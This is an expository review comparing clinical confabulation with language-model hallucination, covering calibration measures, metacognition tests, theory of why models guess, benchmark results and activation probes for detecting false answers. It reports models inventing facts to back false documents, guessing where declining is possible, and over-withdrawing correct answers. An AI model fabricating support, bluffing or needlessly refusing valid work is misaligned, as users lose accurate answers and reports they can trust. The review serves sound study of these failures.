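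The labels are not fully reliable, because a model can also guess the right answer by luck. If it had a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly each time, and the guesses were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer about 65% of the time. The question would then count as a semantic illusion even though the model had no useful knowledge of the answer. In the study, Llama answered the typical semantic illusion correctly on only 13% of paraphrases, and Gemma on 17%. Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how much knowledge is inaccessible, since further paraphrases can only lower the rate, but lucky guesses could make that limit too low.

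Even if the labels are accurate, "confabulation" here means that the relevant knowledge is absent or inaccessible. By contrast, patients often retrieve a real memory but put it in the wrong context, as Mrs. B did, perhaps without using knowledge that would correct it. An error that persists despite available knowledge is closer to what Kim and colleagues call a semantic illusion. They take that name from the Moses question, which healthy people also get wrong.

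Papers can even give the same error opposite names. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* counts the model as confabulating when it switches between two targets for sotorasib, because its answer is unstable. Under the rephrasing test, the same error is a semantic illusion, because one of the answers is right. Marín uses "confabulation" for answers outside the range of plausible responses, so naming Sydney as the capital of Australia would be an ordinary factual error. A method that detects confabulations well under one paper's definition may therefore be useless under another's.

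### A clinical typology applied to a small model

*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, draws more directly on clinical research. It adapts Kopelman's distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation to 200 outputs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that can write out its reasoning before answering. Three measurements stand in for clinical features: how concentrated the model's word probabilities are (for confident delivery), how much it elaborates (for storytelling), and the gap between its self-reported and actual confidence (for failed self-monitoring).

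The model attempted every trivia question with reasoning switched on, but refused 69% of them with it switched off. The paper classed 66% of the answers given with reasoning as confabulations, 29% spontaneous and 37% provoked. Accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without it. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show most of this change in behavior.

The clinical labels add less. A patient's spontaneous confabulation has no evident trigger, but every answer in this experiment responds to a trivia question. The answers labelled "spontaneous" are the long, confident ones. The classification agreed fairly well with hand labels on 50 examples (κ = 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but this doesn't show that the categories reflect the same kinds of failure as in patients.

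The refusals also don't show that a check was working. Without reasoning, the model attempted about 31% of the questions and answered 3% of all the questions correctly, so roughly nine in ten attempts were wrong. A useful check would have prevented more of these wrong answers. The effect of reasoning also seems to depend on the model. In *TRAPSBench*, reasoning improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's ability to decline unanswerable questions by 4 to 13 percentage points. The ICML result may therefore be peculiar to one very small model.

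### Confidence and fluency

Patients and models both make false statements without hesitation, and patients also feel strongly that they are right. A model's confidence has to be measured in some other way, and the result depends on the measure. Kazei measured the probability Qwen3-1.7B gave each token it produced. The average was about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in incorrect ones, with a large overlap, and the most confident fabrications reached about 0.95. Refusals also scored highly. A high probability can just mean that the wording is predictable, so token probability resembles a patient's fluent delivery more than a patient's conviction.

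Some evidence suggests that false text is more story-like than true text, as one might expect if a tendency to tell coherent stories produced the falsehoods. Sui and colleagues used a classifier trained to recognise stories to score responses in three collections of dialogue. The false responses scored higher in all three, including 0.620 against 0.518 in one and 0.655 against 0.638 in another. But in the first of these two, people wrote the original responses. In the second, ChatGPT produced the false responses, and Marín notes that such collections generally contain falsehoods that a model wrote on request. Both comparisons therefore provide little evidence about the errors a model makes while trying to answer correctly.

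Fluency isn't essential to clinical confabulation either. Patient C was severely impaired on a standard test of verbal fluency, yet he confabulated about his past and his present circumstances. Patients are convincing mostly because their stories are plausible, and in this respect they are much like models.

### Intent, cause and content

The lack of intent to deceive is the easiest similarity to establish and probably the least informative, since a thermometer has no such intent either. It is notable in patients because they sincerely believe what they say, which clinicians can see when a patient packs a bag for work or prepares for guests who aren't coming. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* suggests that models "may honestly believe" in the missing section of the prompt. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because a model that simply continued the text as instructed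 would behave the same way.

The causes differ more clearly, since confabulation in patients follows injury or disease, while a model fabricates when it is working as designed. De Boer and colleagues attribute the models' errors to missing or biased training data, ambiguous prompts and excessive reliance on statistical patterns. They also compare temperature, a model's randomness setting, with dopamine, which influences how well the brain separates signal from noise, but they say the likeness is only one of function. Randomness can't be the main cause of fabrication, because the model Kazei tested still got half the questions wrong when it always chose the most probable token.

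Patients and models may differ most in what they make up. Patients confabulate mainly about their own lives, and their general knowledge is often intact. Patient C made most of his errors about personal events and no more than usual about general knowledge, although the earlier patient made unusually many there too. A model has no childhood or career to misremember, and the fabrications that worry its users are about drugs, court cases and references. The difference isn't absolute, since Kan and colleagues found that some patients do accept false general statements. Patients' and models' errors also both draw on real material. The model attached G12D, a real mutation, to the wrong drug, much as Mrs. B attached a reception, a real kind of event, to the wrong evening, though she had lived through such evenings and the model has only learned which words tend to occur together.

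### Resistance to correction

Patients typically resist correction, and some make up new claims to defend a false one. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with frontal damage who had been married for 30 years but said it had been four months. When someone asked how he could already have four children, he falsely replied that they were adopted.

Models can show nearly the opposite weakness. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave several models documents containing false information and examined 2,763 responses that followed the documents. In some, the model claimed to know independently that the false information was true. A Llama model did so in 15.2% of its responses by the initial count, or about 9% after correction for counting errors. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, the model wrote that there was indeed a village of that name in Nebraska.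 The two DeepSeek models made such claims less often, in 5.4% and 3.6% of cases.

Henry and the Llama model both invented a supporting fact, but Henry was defending his own claim against a challenge, while the model was supporting someone else's. A safeguard that made models keep their first answers might reduce this error but also make them more like Henry. Not all patients are stubborn, though. The woman who could be talked into a false reality in five minutes was highly suggestible, which makes her more like the models than Henry is.

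One response from a Gemini model is closer to the case of the man who admitted that his view didn't look like Bordeaux but still insisted he was there. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that the document was wrong, but its answer still followed the document. This shows that a model can produce a correct objection that has no effect on its answer, though a single response can't show that this is common.

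### A lost monitor, or one that never existed

The most serious difference is in the monitor. On most of the theories above, a confabulating patient has lost a check that once worked. Before her aneurysm burst, the psychiatrist could presumably tell a memory of work from a present obligation. The injury removed that ability but left others intact. Clinicians could therefore compare patients like her with healthy people and with amnesic patients who still had the ability, and watch some patients regain it.

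A language model has no earlier, healthy state to compare it with, and its false answers come out of the same computation as its true ones. It also lacks the kind of correction that shaped the brain's check. In Schnider's account, that check developed from a response to rewards that fail to arrive, so events themselves supply the correction. When a model invents a reference, the conversation can continue normally. Pretraining doesn't supply the correction either, because the model learns to predict text whether or not the text is true. An engineer who took the clinical comparison literally would look for a broken part that may not exist.

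In *Automatic minds*, Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025) compare language models to people under hypnosis instead. They start from an account of human control in which routine actions run automatically and a supervisory system intervenes when something is new or difficult. Hypnosis temporarily suppresses this system, and they argue that language models have no equivalent of it. The comparison is open to the same objection, since a hypnotised person also has a supervisory system, which returns afterwards. Riva and colleagues later qualify their claim, citing research suggesting that models have some ability to monitor themselves. They conclude that the main problem is that models' self-evaluation is unreliable, not that it is completely absent. De Boer and colleagues make a similar concession. Their table of parallels lists "no built-in fact-checking" for language models, but they say in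 the text that GPT-4 and GPT-5 have rudimentary self-monitoring.

A model may have a monitor even if nobody designed one, because training can produce abilities that developers didn't specify. Experiments on models are needed to find out whether a usable check is among them. The objection does defeat the simpler argument that, since a patient can recover a check, similar exercises would create one in a model. Dalla Barba's theory would weaken that argument further, because it holds that the patients never lost a monitor.

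The clinical work is still a useful source of hypotheses. One is that a system can contain the knowledge needed to reject an answer and give the answer anyway. Researchers can test this in a model without assuming that it has anything like an orbitofrontal cortex or that it once worked better.

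## Does a model's confidence track whether it is right?

The simplest place to look for any warning that a language model's answer is wrong is the model's confidence. Researchers can measure confidence by reading the probability the model gave to its answer, asking it to state a percentage, or letting it decline to answer and recording when it does. They have to assess calibration and discrimination separately, because a model can have either without the other.

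### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. If it gives every answer 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of those answers are right. But its confidence has no discrimination, meaning it doesn't help a user tell the three wrong answers from the right ones. Now suppose it gives the seven right answers 90% and the three wrong ones 60%. The model is badly calibrated, because every answer it rated at 60% was wrong. Yet its discrimination is perfect, so a user who ignores every answer below 75% keeps all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

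The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If every answer gets 70% confidence, all the answers fall in one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so the error is 0. The sorted numbers are more useful, but their error is higher, at 0.7 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.6| = 0.25.

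The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If every answer has 70% confidence, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. With the sorted numbers, the right answer has higher confidence in every pair and the AUROC is 1. If the model had given one wrong answer 95% confidence, that answer would have ranked above all seven right ones, and the AUROC would have dropped to 14/21, or 0.67.

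AUROC partly depends on how good the model is at the questions themselves. Psychologists deal with this by comparing two quantities, d′ and meta-d′. In a true-or-false test, d′ measures how well someone tells true statements from false ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The measure d′ shows how well a person tells true statements from false ones. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the hit rate is the share of true statements that the person calls true, the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements that the person calls true, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Rates of 84% and 16% give a d′ of about 2. Meta-d′ is calculated from the person's confidence ratings. It is the d′ that would produce ratings this good at separating right answers from wrong ones if the person's confidence reflected all the evidence behind their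 answers. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.2, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.6, which means that the ratings reflected only some of that evidence. A ratio of 1 means that they reflected all of it, and a ratio above 1 means that they also reflected information that the answers did not. The method needs a restricted format such as a two-way choice, but most of what people ask a chatbot is open-ended. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-monitoring in models, notes that extending the method to open-ended answers remains unexplored.

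The confabulating aneurysm patients who were equally confident in right and wrong details fail on discrimination. Their AUROC would be near 0.5 and their meta-d′ near zero, so the ratio would also be near zero, provided they could do the task at all. Their calibration error would probably be poor as well, but that is easier to work around. A doctor who knew that a patient was right 60% of the time could treat each statement as 60% likely to be true, though she still wouldn't know which statements to believe. By contrast, N.A., the amnesic man who could predict which facts he would later recognise, had a bad memory but good discrimination.

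A developer faces the same problem as the doctor. Rescaling a model's confidence can correct its average level, but it doesn't change how the answers rank, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence.

### Tests that make the model act on its confidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), the usual starting point for this research, compared the probability a model gave to a multiple-choice answer with how often such answers were correct. It found that models could to some extent distinguish the questions they got right from the ones they got wrong. Multiple choice is a fairly easy test because the right answer is always among the options. The probabilities might also be informative without influencing what the model does.

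Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore borrowed a method from research on animals, which cannot report how sure they are but can opt out of a trial. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and can either answer it or hand it over to a teammate whose record it has seen. The team tries to get as many questions right as possible, so the model should hand over those it would get wrong, which Ackerman had identified in an earlier test. Ackerman also controlled for features that make a question look hard to anyone, such as its topic and length. Otherwise, a model could do well by handing over anything that looked obscure, much as the small model Kazei tested declined questions about recent events.

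After these corrections, the correlation between getting a question right earlier and choosing to answer it rather than delegate it never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. Many of the correlations were still reliably above zero, and newer models tended to do better. Where Ackerman could see the models' probabilities, they only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75), which limits how well a model can delegate based on them. Ackerman also tested whether the models acted on their uncertainty by comparing their decisions with how widely they had spread their probabilities over the answer options. That correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, which seems to reflect post-training more than a lack of information.

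In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the model sees a question again, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and must choose a different one. It doesn't see the earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would have said and avoid that. Since any change of wording can change a model's answer, Ackerman compared the results with those from a version in which the model was told its earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but the effect was modest. At least one of Ackerman's alternative explanations accounted for it in all of these models except the GPT models.

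### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, let models answer first and then asked whether they wanted to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether they would bet on it. Twenty models each took 524 questions in six tasks, on subjects such as learning invented words, social understanding and comparing numbers. The main measure is the withdraw delta:

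withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores +30 points. A model that withdraws all of its answers or none of them scores zero.

Eight models averaged at least +15 points. Five others, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept nearly every answer whether or not it was right. DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on five of the tasks, although almost all of them were correct. The models behaved most like the patients on six trick questions about invented words. Seventeen of the twenty models got all six wrong, yet kept and bet on every answer.

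Cacioli reports that the models' ranking by accuracy is largely the reverse of their ranking by withdraw delta, but the paper also gives a correlation of +0.16 between accuracy and average delta, which suggests that the two are nearly unrelated. Some of the deltas also rest on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest average delta, +39.4 points, and much of that comes from a delta of +93 on the number task. Its accuracy on that task implies two wrong answers out of 88, so it would score +93 by withdrawing both of them and six of the 86 right ones. Without the number task, its average drops to about 26 points.

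The classification of models into types is also somewhat fragile, since moving the cut-offs by five percentage points reclassifies about half of them. Each model saw each question only once, and a model's readiness to withdraw may partly reflect its response style. The large differences between models are probably real, but a single ranking of models by self-monitoring would be premature. The result also depended on the task, even within one model. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had a delta of zero on questions designed to test calibration and +59 on social understanding.

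Models with a good withdraw delta also weren't always cautious before answering. In the sixth task, models could answer directly, give up half the credit for a hint, or decline and receive a quarter of the credit. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both answered directly 98.6% of the time, although both were fairly good at withdrawing wrong answers afterwards.

The wider literature that Liu and colleagues survey is similarly mixed. They judge the models' discrimination to be generally weak to moderate. Commercial models discriminated better than people in some experiments, for example when predicting American football results, but these experiments tended to use fewer than 50 examples. Models were underconfident on a coaching task and overconfident on several others. Unlike people in the same research, they also struggled to adjust their confidence based on how they had just performed. In another set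 of studies, GPT models mostly failed to predict what they would later remember, a task similar to the test that N.A. passed.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure confidence. When models stated their confidence from 0 to 100, more than three-quarters of the replies fell on just three numbers, and a scale from 0 to 20 discriminated better between right and wrong answers. Stated confidence produced meta-d′/d′ ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92, while token probabilities produced ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05. The two ranges come from different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model's stated percentage can leave out information that its probabilities contain.

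### What post-training and long reasoning change

The best-known evidence that post-training makes a model's confidence less reliable comes from GPT-4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts of the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. Its probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but much less well after reinforcement learning. In a talk of the same title, co-author Vempala blames the practice of penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

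Other results are more encouraging. Ackerman cites work from 2023 in which larger models trained with reinforcement learning from human ratings could state well-calibrated confidence in words. Liu and colleagues describe Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 models before and after post-training. The models' d′ and meta-d′ were nearly identical before and after, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ fell only slightly, with a larger drop in science than in subjects such as history or literature.

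These findings are compatible if post-training mainly inflates the model's confidence in all its answers. In the ten-answer example, confidence could rise from 90% to 99% for the right answers and from 60% to 95% for the wrong ones, and the AUROC would still be 1. A chart like the one for GPT-4 shows only calibration, so it can't show that the model had lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

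Long reasoning gives a model more chances to notice a mistake and does correct some errors, but it may not help the model know when it is wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Liu and colleagues report a study in which long reasoning improved accuracy but made confidence a poorer guide to whether the model was right, although the tasks all involved manipulating digits. In another study, reasoning models were no better than ordinary ones at predicting whether they would succeed.

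In Cacioli's battery, reasoning was associated with opposite extremes. An 80-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen averaged +29.5 points without extended reasoning, while the reasoning version averaged +1.5 because it kept nearly all its answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly all of its answers, while DeepSeek V3.2, run without long reasoning, kept 97.8% of its answers on the calibration task. Ackerman found that models tended to do worse at the Delegate Game in thinking mode, when measured by their answer probabilities, because they were almost certain of one option by the time they answered. Once the reasoning has arrived at option B, the next token is very likely to be B, so its probability mostly shows that the answer agrees with the reasoning. The contrary evidence includes the video test, in which reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at declining unanswerable questions. Reasoning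 does not seem to consistently improve or harm a model's confidence.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that some false answers follow from the statistics of pretraining, even if every sentence in the training text is true. They connect two tasks, producing valid statements and recognising them. For the recognition task, which they call Is-It-Valid, imagine a list in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort the list crudely, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

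err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here, err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of the list that it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, so |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and the total probability that those statements have in its training text.

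The proof covers the two ways the model can missort the list, which are accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. The model gives each error it accepts a probability above 1/|E|, so it must sometimes generate those errors. The valid statements it rejects make up some share of the training text, and unless δ is large, about the same share of the model's output must fall below the cut-off. Valid statements below the cut-off each have a probability of 1/|E| or less, so together they make up very little of the model's output, at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of that share must be errors. The factor of 2 comes from valid statements and errors each filling only half the list.

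A person's birthday could be any of 365 dates, and nothing else about the person reveals which one. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model can do no better than chance at telling the correct date from a wrong one. Its error rate at that task, err_iiv, is then close to one half, and the rate at which it generates wrong dates, err, is close to 1. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

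The paper estimates how many facts a model will have missed using an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, had already shown this for a simpler case with no questions and no option of declining. The exact bound in the newer paper subtracts several corrections, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This correction is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for a hundred million, so the bound is useful only for very large collections of facts, such as those language models learn from.

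The theorem allows for a well-calibrated model that never fabricates. Its δ concerns how closely the model imitates its training text, and pretraining keeps δ small because rescaling the probabilities could otherwise lower the training penalty. An assistant that says "I don't know" whenever it has not learned a birthday imitates the text badly, so its δ is large. Yet every birthday it does give could be right, and its stated confidence could be perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues say that the errors are inevitable only for pretrained models. A program that looked up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise declined to answer would make no errors.

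### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach models to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Abbott rejects this explanation in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, but quotes OpenAI's summary of it, which again uses a birthday example. A model that guesses "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that says "I don't know" is certain to get none. Over thousands of questions, the guessing model scores higher. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

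They propose stating in the question how confident the model must be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). A model with an 80% chance of being right can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. With a 60% chance, it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 75%, answering and declining have the same expected score. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% gives 9.

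Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical", and the claim about benchmarks is less secure than the theorem. The paper proves that guessing is the best strategy on a right-or-wrong test, but it does not measure how much such tests have shaped any particular model. It also gives no reason to think that better scoring would be enough. The model that is 70% confident in everything would answer every question at t = 0.5 and none at t = 0.75, so it would never pick out its three wrong answers. The model that gave 90% and 60% would earn all seven points at t = 0.75 and lose none. Changing the penalty rewards a model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and developers can train on such a score, but the scoring rule itself provides no information about which answers are wrong.

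### How often current models answer wrongly or decline

At least one prominent benchmark now deducts points for errors. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the penalty for each wrong answer is 1 point. Its "hallucination rate" is unusually defined as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, so a model that declines every question has a rate of zero.

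In the results for version 1.1, released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. These figures are enough to work out roughly how each model behaved and how the same answers would score under other penalties.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
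| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or only partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher on a conventional test but much lower at t = 0.75, although it might decline more often if told about the larger penalty for wrong answers. It gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on about 69% of the questions it didn't get right. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, behaved much the same on a different set of hard questions. It got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, according to hugobowne's summary of a system card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*. That leaves 27% wrong, or about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

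The Gemini models give far fewer wrong answers than they did a year ago, mostly, it seems, because they decline to answer more often. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark that November, the leading models scored only slightly above zero. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, so it must have answered about 40% of all the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is only a few points higher, but it answers only about 5% of the questions wrongly. Easier questions are unlikely to explain the improvement, because although the questions have changed since then, version 1.1 removed some that had become too easy.

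Kalai and colleagues would hope to see this after a benchmark started deducting points for errors, but it doesn't show that the benchmark caused it. By contrast, Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Developers' own error rates can be hard to compare, because a change of definition or method can apparently affect them as much as a new model does. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it revised the model's hallucination rate in its announcement from 4.2% to 2%. OpenAI also revised the figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its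 best estimate of performance.

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question, so a low rate doesn't show that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, though it is far smaller than the models that led on accuracy.

Gemini 4 Carbon's result is harder to explain by caution alone. It got about 93% of questions right, excluding those it declined or got partly right. If it had declined questions at random, it would also have got about 93% right by answering everything, but no model in the ranking got more than 68%. Whether it declined must therefore have depended to a considerable degree on whether it knew the answer. It might still have relied on how obscure each question looked. These scores can't rule that out, as Ackerman's controls were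 meant to.

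## Do a model's internal states reveal that an answer is false?

Gemini 4 Carbon could decline the right questions only if something in its computation distinguished the facts it had learned from those it hadn't. Before a model produces a token, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations. Anyone with access to the model's inner workings can record them and test whether the activations differ between true and false statements.

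### How to build a probe

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and estimates whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half true and half false. They ran each one through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activations at the final full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. Each of the model's 32 layers gives 4,096 numbers per statement. They fitted a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the statements and tested it on the rest.

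A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. A simple method sets the weights to the difference between the averages, (2, −1), and sets b to −2.5, which puts the dividing line halfway between the averages. A new statement with activations (2.5, 1) then gets a total of 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, and p is 0.82. One with activations (1.5, 2) gets −1.5, and p is 0.18.

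A probe can score well on new statements of the kind it was trained on without detecting whether they are true. A probe trained on statements about cities might only detect that "Paris" and "France" often occur together, and testing it on more cities would not expose the mistake. Harder tests use other topics, negated sentences or a different collection of questions.

Early results were promising. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, starting with Azaria and Mitchell, who in 2023 trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. Burns and colleagues did this without truth labels, by searching for a direction in the activations along which a statement followed by "True" and the same statement followed by "False" got opposite readings. Marks and Tegmark found that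 a linear probe was enough and often worked on new topics. Orgad and colleagues then moved from statements written by people to the model's own answers, which matter more for self-monitoring. Their probes detected errors but transferred poorly from one set of questions to another.

### Fabricated names and dates in long answers

A long answer can mix real and invented details, so a single label for the whole answer is of little use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) labelled individual entities, such as names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and marked whether it found support. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the team planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 729 of them but also flagged about 16% of the unchanged entities.

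The team trained probes on about 25,000 labelled answers. A probe near the end of the network scores every token as the model produces it. An entity's score is the highest among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's earlier layers. Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with measures of uncertainty, including the spread of the model's token probabilities and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B for separating fabricated entities from real ones or, in mathematics, wrong solutions from right ones.

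| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (not in training) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (not in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On trivia with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, the spread of token probabilities scored higher (0.94) than the linear probe (0.92). The LoRA scores are weaker evidence about what the original model contains, because the adapters change its computation and may create some of the signal that the probe picks up.

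These scores are still too low for an alarm that users could rely on. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the real entities, the LoRA probe found 72% of the fabricated ones in long factual answers. If an answer contained 100 entities and ten were fabricated, the probe would flag about seven of the fabricated entities and nine of the real ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but when it reduced fabrication meaningfully, about half of the correct answers were lost too.

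The method also has trouble with false claims that combine real things. Sotorasib and the mutation G12D both exist, so an answer that wrongly links them contains no invented entity. The labelling procedure sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but the probes were not designed for them.

Probes trained on long answers worked almost as well on short ones, while probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones. A probe attached to one model could also detect fabrications in another model's text, usually scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of its result on its own model's text. Obeso and colleagues see this as a sign that the probes capture general features of factuality. Much of the signal also can't be a trace of how the answer was produced, since the model with the probe only processed text that another model had written. The probe seems to rely more on its model's knowledge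 of the subject than on a record of guessing. Probes on larger models did better, which fits this interpretation because larger models tend to know more, but those probes also had more adjustable parameters.

### Do probes work on new kinds of statement?

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities, and from the fourth layer on, the probes classified such statements almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10 they got negated statements almost entirely backwards, with an AUROC near 0. For example, they classified "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. The early-layer probes had probably learned something like whether the city and country belong together, which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated. Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms. A study of a single layer could therefore conclude either that truth probes work on negated statements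 or that they don't, depending on the layer.

Counting was harder. Some statements gave the number of cities, out of five listed, that were in a certain country. Probes trained on these statements reached 0.82 on others of the same kind, but probes trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the five-city statements. A probe trained on sums with three operations reached only 0.59 on other such sums when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could do the sums, so the signal may be weak because the model had not worked out the answer.

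*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with a probe AUROC of 0.84 for anatomy, where Llama 3.1 8B answered 68% of the questions correctly, and 0.61 for abstract algebra, where it answered 34% correctly. The style of a question may matter less than its content. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a change of source could make a probe fail on medical questions, while a change of linguistic register harmed its performance much less.

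*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest test of transfer, using Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This suggests that the probes don't strictly track truth about the real world, since "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true among the facts within fiction.

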